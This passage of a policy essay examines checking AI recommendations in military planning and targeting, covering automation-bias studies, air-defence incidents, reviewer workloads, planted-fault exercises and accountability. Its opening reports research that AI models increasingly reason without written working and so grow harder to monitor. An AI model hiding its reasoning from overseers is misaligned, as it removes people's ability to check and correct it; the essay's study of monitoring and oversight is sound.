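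That weakening now seems to be under way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studies monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. On December 2, 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

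One reason is that models can do more reasoning without writing it down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, the hardest maths problems that earlier models could solve without written working would take a strong student about six minutes. GPT-6 Astra can solve problems that would take the student about 40 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. None of this research concerns military plans, but a model that can solve such problems without written working could presumably choose a convoy's route that way too.

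An error in the written reasoning is therefore a good reason to stop, but the absence of errors is only a weak reason to go ahead. A paired test also works on explanations. If the model wrote that it chose the route because of the tide, but it chooses the same route when the tide is reversed, the tide probably did not determine its choice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to preserve readable reasoning and to consider making suppliers declare where it is unreliable. Both measures would help investigators after a failure, even if the reasoning becomes less useful for checking recommendations beforehand.

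### Matching the checks to the decision

The rule for deciding whether a check is worth its delay also applies to each additional check, provided the staff counts only the faults that earlier checks would have missed. Suppose five convoy schedules in 100 are still bad after the rule checks and the simulator. As before, a bad schedule does 100 points of harm and each minute of delay does 0.1. A second model that takes two minutes and catches a third of the remaining bad schedules prevents an average of 1.7 points of harm per schedule and adds 0.2 through delay. A separate staff cell that takes three hours and catches 60 per cent of them prevents 3 points but adds 18. The staff should therefore use the second model and skip the cell.

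The answer changes for a strike on a building near homes. If a mistake there does 10,000 points of harm and the other figures stay the same, the cell prevents 300 points and is well worth three hours.

Whether an action can be undone matters as well as the size of the loss. A convoy can turn back until it enters the strait, so the staff can keep checking the recommendation after the convoy sails, but they have to finish checking before a bombing because it can't be undone.

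| Recommendation | Can the force undo it? | Time available | Checks before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order in which ships refuel | Yes | Hours | Rules |
| Tomorrow's convoy schedule | Until the ships enter the strait | Eight hours | Rules, simulator, sources for essential facts, second model |
| Strike on a fixed building | No | A day or more | All of these, plus a separate staff cell with the raw reports |
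| Strike on a launcher that is about to move | No | 20 minutes | Rules, sources, a live image of who is nearby |
| Interceptor against an incoming missile | No | Seconds | Rules that testers have proved in advance |

Every recommendation should go through the rule checks, because they take almost no time or computing power. If the force cannot undo an action, at least one check should use information that the plan did not. When there is no time for that check, the commander should prefer an option that can still be changed, such as tracking the launcher instead of bombing it, unless waiting puts lives at immediate risk.

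All these checks depend on someone having decided what counts as a fault. A program that counts the ships passing each day cannot test whether keeping the strait open is still worth losing ships and crews, or whether the political leadership would now accept less traffic in return for a ceasefire. Software can also estimate how many civilians a strike would kill, but it has no fixed threshold for when that number is excessive for the military advantage gained.

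## Making human review catch errors

Officers who review a recommendation have to make the judgments that software cannot. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists three decisions that AI now informs: the choice of target, the amount of force, and the weight to give civilian harm. An officer's signature records approval of the result, but it is not evidence that the officer thought about all three decisions or would have noticed a fault.

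Reviewers need time to do this. At the pace of the first day in Iran, one target every 86 seconds, ten reviewers who never stopped would have about 14 minutes for each target. If each worked an eight-hour shift, they would have less than five minutes.

### Disputed accounts from Gaza

The best-known account of hurried review comes from Gaza. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants for attack. An unnamed intelligence officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the check often confirmed only that the person was a man. According to the magazine's sources, the army knew that about 10 per cent of the system's identifications were wrong.

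The Israeli military denied this account, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants, that the software was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also says the reports of seconds-long reviews are probably incorrect. Citing later journalism, it says the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders required in an identification.

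Nobody has published the review times, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute. The two explanations call for different remedies. Rushed analysts need more time, but more time will not stop analysts from passing weak identifications that the commander's threshold allows.

Witnesses from organisations including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment raised similar concerns on September 16, 2026, at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in the US House of Representatives. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported their warning that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The Pentagon takes a more favourable view. In written testimony in May 2026, Stanley (2026) said engineers had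 studied how targeting staffs work and built Maven's tools to "amplify human judgment". Both views may be right, since a tool can show an analyst more information and leave less time to check it.

### What experiments show about automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. It leads people to follow bad advice and to do nothing when the machine fails to give a warning. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error: rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than one's own judgement.

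*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military-themed experiment, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant completed ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

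Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, people with a little background in AI relied on it most, with a predicted switching rate of 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Telling participants that the AI had been extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points.

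These figures measure how often participants relied on advice, not how often they were wrong. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing doesn't become less accurate by following advice.

Kahn and her co-authors repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated civilians from the earlier survey. The cadets switched answers in 14 per cent of rounds and the civilians in 23 per cent. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been tested extensively, but this made almost no difference to the civilians. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, the civilians changed a correct answer to a wrong one 9 per cent of the time. If half of the advice was wrong, as the design intended, they were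 misled by nearly one in five bad recommendations.

Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that military training explains the cadets' results. The cadets were better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the other group, so they had less need of advice. The surveys were also three years apart. The finding about testing is still useful. If officers respond to evidence of how well a system was tested, the staff should put its measured failure rates where reviewers will see them.

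No public study appears to have measured how often serving officers catch faults in plans from a language model. The closest evidence comes from medicine. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in AI, six cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. Half received sound advice throughout, while the others received advice containing deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 85 per cent and the second 73, so errors got through even though these were trained professionals working on familiar problems.

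*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research in which people accepted demonstrably wrong automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time. That is several times the rate in the aircraft experiment. Because the rates differ so much between studies, a headquarters has to measure how often its own reviewers catch errors rather than rely on a published figure.

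### Whether a better system makes review worse

People check a system less when it is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review, which found that users made more errors from too little checking when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Pfaff draws on similar work to argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable.

Pfaff's warning goes too far as a general rule. Suppose 90 per cent of a system's recommendations are good and an alert reviewer catches 60 per cent of the bad ones. Four bad recommendations in every 100 get through. If a better system is right 97 per cent of the time and its bored reviewer catches only 10 per cent of the bad recommendations, fewer than three get through. The force is still better off with the second system, but it loses most of the benefit of review, because an alert reviewer would have let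 through only about one. The warning applies more strongly if the remaining errors are the grave ones, or if an enemy can cause them at will.

Distrusting AI can also make decisions worse. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were mostly in decision tasks and in cases where the AI alone outperformed the people alone.

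The DASH-3 figures show how this could happen to a planning staff. Suppose 97 per cent of a tool's plans are viable, and a reviewer rejects half of the bad plans but also 30 per cent of the good ones. If the staff replaces every rejected plan with its own, and 48 per cent of those are viable, only 83 per cent of the final plans will be viable, so the review makes the result worse even though it catches faults. To avoid this, a reviewer should send a faulty plan back for repair, as the checking programs do.

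### Patriot and Aegis

Two American air defence systems have produced both errors over the decades. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen (CNAS, 2017). According to Breaking Defense, these were two of only 11 Patriot launches. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* notes that the Pentagon's investigation found that the system's automated functions contributed to the shootdowns.

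Patriot had human operators, but Horowitz and Kahn describe an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that in the hands of a poorly trained crew such a weapon is "a de facto fully automated system". The second shootdown came after the Army had introduced safety measures meant to put humans firmly in control, so a new approval step had not enabled the crew to spot a mistake.

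CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's shipboard Aegis system to show that two services can use similar automation differently. The Navy generally kept its crews more closely involved in decisions to fire. Doctrine, training and certification can create or reduce automation bias. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two systems have different jobs and shootdowns are rare.

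Aegis ships have also shot down aircraft by mistake. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 civilians. Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion, because the system had correctly identified an airliner but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) attributes the shootdown to insufficient preparation for ambiguous signals. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down a US fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile (*A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, New Lines Magazine).

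*Machine Failing* (2024) places more of the blame on how the software was developed. In an earlier Patriot failure, the computer lost precision when crews left it running for long periods. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a patch, but did not prioritize it because they doubted anyone would run the computer that long. Better-trained operators would not have solved the problem unless someone had told them to restart the computer. Reviewers of a planning system should therefore have a way to reach its developers, and the developers should have a reason to watch how the staff works.

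### Ways to improve a review

Kahn and colleagues cite 2025 research that found the best designs make people engage critically with a recommendation and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. There is less evidence for particular measures than their popularity suggests, and most of it comes from outside the military.

**Judging first.** Reviewers can record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that measures of this kind reduced overreliance more than explanations did, although participants liked them least. But everyone in the aircraft experiment also judged first, and many still switched to wrong answers. In a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that those who recorded their view first agreed less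 often with the AI, whether or not it was right. Reviewers who judge first will therefore reject some good advice along with the extra faults they catch.

An officer in the strait can't write a full convoy plan just to check one, but could spend three minutes reading the raw reports and writing down the hours when the lane is safe, the number of ships fit to sail and the main danger of the day. If the recommendation conflicts with any of these, the officer knows which part of it to check.

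**Showing several options.** An officer who is shown two or three plans, with the drawbacks of each, has to choose between them rather than just approve one. The closest evidence is a flight simulator study in which Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave 27 pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. The aid helped when it was accurate, but when it was wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid. The harm was greater when the display gave instructions than when it only described the ice. This supports giving officers the facts behind a choice, but it does not show that listing options works. Options from one system may also all contain the same mistake.

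Armies like to assign someone to argue against the plan, and Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want officers to make a habit of challenging the AI's recommendations. But in experiments by Nemeth and colleagues (2001), groups thought more broadly when one member really disagreed than when someone had been told to object, which suggests that assigned dissent is a weak substitute. In the strait, the separate cell that plans from the raw reports would come closer to real dissent.

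**Capping the caseload.** In the nine-country experiment, participants relied on the AI more in rounds that gave them less time or hid more of the aircraft. The difference was only about 3.5 percentage points, but the rounds lasted seconds, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a whole shift. Medicine has a precedent for a cap in the US rules that limit technicians who screen smear tests for cancer to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. Under the same limit, ten reviewers could check at most 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

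Suppose 3 per cent of the targets on a list are wrong, and ten reviewers catch 40 per cent of those when they spend five minutes on each target and 65 per cent when they spend 12. In one eight-hour shift, they can review nearly 1,000 targets at the faster pace, and they miss about 18 wrong ones. A cap of 400 targets per shift gives them 12 minutes for each, and they miss about four. Much of that fall comes from striking fewer targets, but the number missed per 1,000 reviewed also drops, from 18 to about 11. The commander then has to choose between more reviewers and fewer strikes. Targets above the cap must wait for review, because approving them automatically would defeat the cap's purpose.

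Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a law requiring at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills, with exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds might be enough for an operator to stop an obvious mistake, but it would be useless as a standard for reviewing a target list, where reading the date on one record takes about that long.

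Kreps suggests saving reviewers' time with common confidence thresholds, under which a high-confidence identification could be enough to authorise immediate action and a medium-confidence one would go to a human. This is safe only if the confidence figures are accurate, and the figures from the Air Force's experimental targeting system were far too high.

**Training on known failures.** Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with a computer aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though not completely. The study was small, but the method takes little extra work because trainers can take the failures from the system's own log. CSET recommends formal qualifications for operators involved in lethal operations and regular certification of whole units. Both proposals are sensible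 but untested, and certification should depend on how well officers catch faults rather than on classroom hours.

### Planting faults to measure a review

Airports already test their screeners with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A headquarters can test its reviewers the same way in an exercise by hiding faulty recommendations among sound ones. It should not do so on a live target list, where a missed fault could kill people.

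In this invented exercise, the testers planted 40 faults, ten of each type:

| Planted fault | Caught |
|---|---|
| Fuel or timing does not work | 9 of 10 |
| Weapon unsuited to the weather | 8 of 10 |
| Record out of date | 5 of 10 |
| Plan serves the wrong goal | 4 of 10 |
| **Total** | **26 of 40** |

Reviewers caught 65 per cent of the errors, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 48 to 79 per cent. The breakdown by error type is more useful than the total because it suggests that reviewers should concentrate on dates and goals and leave fuel to the software. But with only ten cases per type, the interval for the last row runs from 12 to 74 per cent, so the staff should repeat the exercise before reorganising anything.

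The testers also need to count how many sound plans the reviewers rejected, because the catch rate alone does not show whether the reviewers can tell good plans from bad.

The share of faulty plans in a test affects how many of the faults reviewers catch. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. The participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. Reviewers who expect faults in half of the plans will look harder than they do in routine work. To hide 40 faults at a realistic rate of 3 per cent, testers need about 1,330 recommendations. If ten officers divide these and spend five minutes on each, they need about 11 hours apiece, which fits into a two-day exercise.

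The staff cannot learn from an exercise of this size which remedy works best. To reliably detect an improvement from 65 to 80 per cent, testers would need about 140 planted faults under each of the old and new procedures. Several headquarters could pool their results. Kreps recommends feeding identical inputs to several units and comparing their responses, which would also show whether one unit approves what another rejects.

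Staffs often use the rejection rate instead, because the log already contains it. A low rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are catching errors. Suppose officers reject 20 of 1,000 recommendations, and all 20 are faulty. If the system made 22 faulty recommendations, the officers caught 91 per cent and missed two. If it made 300, they caught 7 per cent and missed 280. The log would show 20 rejections in either case. A high rate is also ambiguous, since it may reflect a bad system, a careful reviewer or an officer who distrusts computers.

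### Loss of skill

Reviewers must know what a good plan looks like to recognise a bad one, and officers have traditionally learned that by writing plans. Pfaff warns that skills, especially mental ones, may decay until they are too hard to regain when the staff needs them. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat worry more about officers who never acquire the skill because software did the work they would have practised on.

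The clearest measurement so far again comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28 per cent of patients before its introduction and in 22 per cent afterwards. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may explain some of the drop, but it appeared within months and among experienced doctors.

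Losing a skill to automation is sometimes acceptable. Few people regret that staff officers no longer calculate fuel by hand. But the US Naval Academy, which stopped teaching detailed navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might attack GPS. Whether staff can safely lose their planning skills likewise depends on whether they could lose the AI system when they need it most, and an enemy in the strait would have good reason to try to disable it.

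The staff can track officers' skill with the method it uses for review. Every few months, a panel would grade one of the schedules officers write without the system, and the officers would look for planted faults unaided. If the scores fall, the officers need more practice without the system. New officers should write and defend a set number of their own plans before they qualify to approve the system's plans.

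### Who answers for a bad decision

Software cannot be held accountable for a mistake, so armies say that a human remains responsible. But when dozens of people contributed to a decision, it is hard to say which of them is responsible. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) warns that AI in targeting can work as a "permission structure", with responsibility that may be impossible to trace. The opposite danger is that one person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for such a person. A reviewer with 20 seconds per target would be in that position.

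A fairer rule is to hold people responsible for what they could control:

| Person | Controlled | Should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The check itself | Faults that a competent officer would have found in the time given |
| Commander | The pace, the number of reviewers, the final decision | Too little time to check; warnings bypassed; the choice to act |
| Official who approved the system | Its permitted uses | Tasks that nobody had tested |
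| Supplier | The product and its known faults | Defects or changes that it concealed |

Tests with faults planted in AI recommendations can show how long reviewers need to catch them. If competent officers catch a certain kind of fault 90 per cent of the time when given ten minutes, but almost never when given one, an investigator can tell whether a reviewer who missed it was careless or the commander had allowed too little time to find it.

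The Office of Rep. Beyer's *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, would write part of this into law. It would require the Pentagon to identify each commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force that involves an AI-enabled system. For lethal uses it would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", which a hurried click could satisfy. A stronger provision, lasting five years, would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), missile defence would be exempt, which is reasonable because a crew with seconds to fire has no time to check a second source. But a non-AI source can still be wrong, as the database entry for the school in Minab was, so the law should also require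 the source to be recent.

The Pentagon could adopt such rules on its own. In an interview with Small Wars Journal (2026), Tsotniashvili objects that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise its own directives without asking Congress. A statute is harder to waive but also slower to correct if the rule turns out to be bad.

Most mistaken strikes are not crimes, because the law of war generally punishes intent or recklessness, not honest error. Criminal trials will hold no one responsible for many bad decisions. A force can still relieve a commander, withdraw a reviewer's qualification, suspend the system and compensate the victims' families, provided its records show who knew what before the strike.
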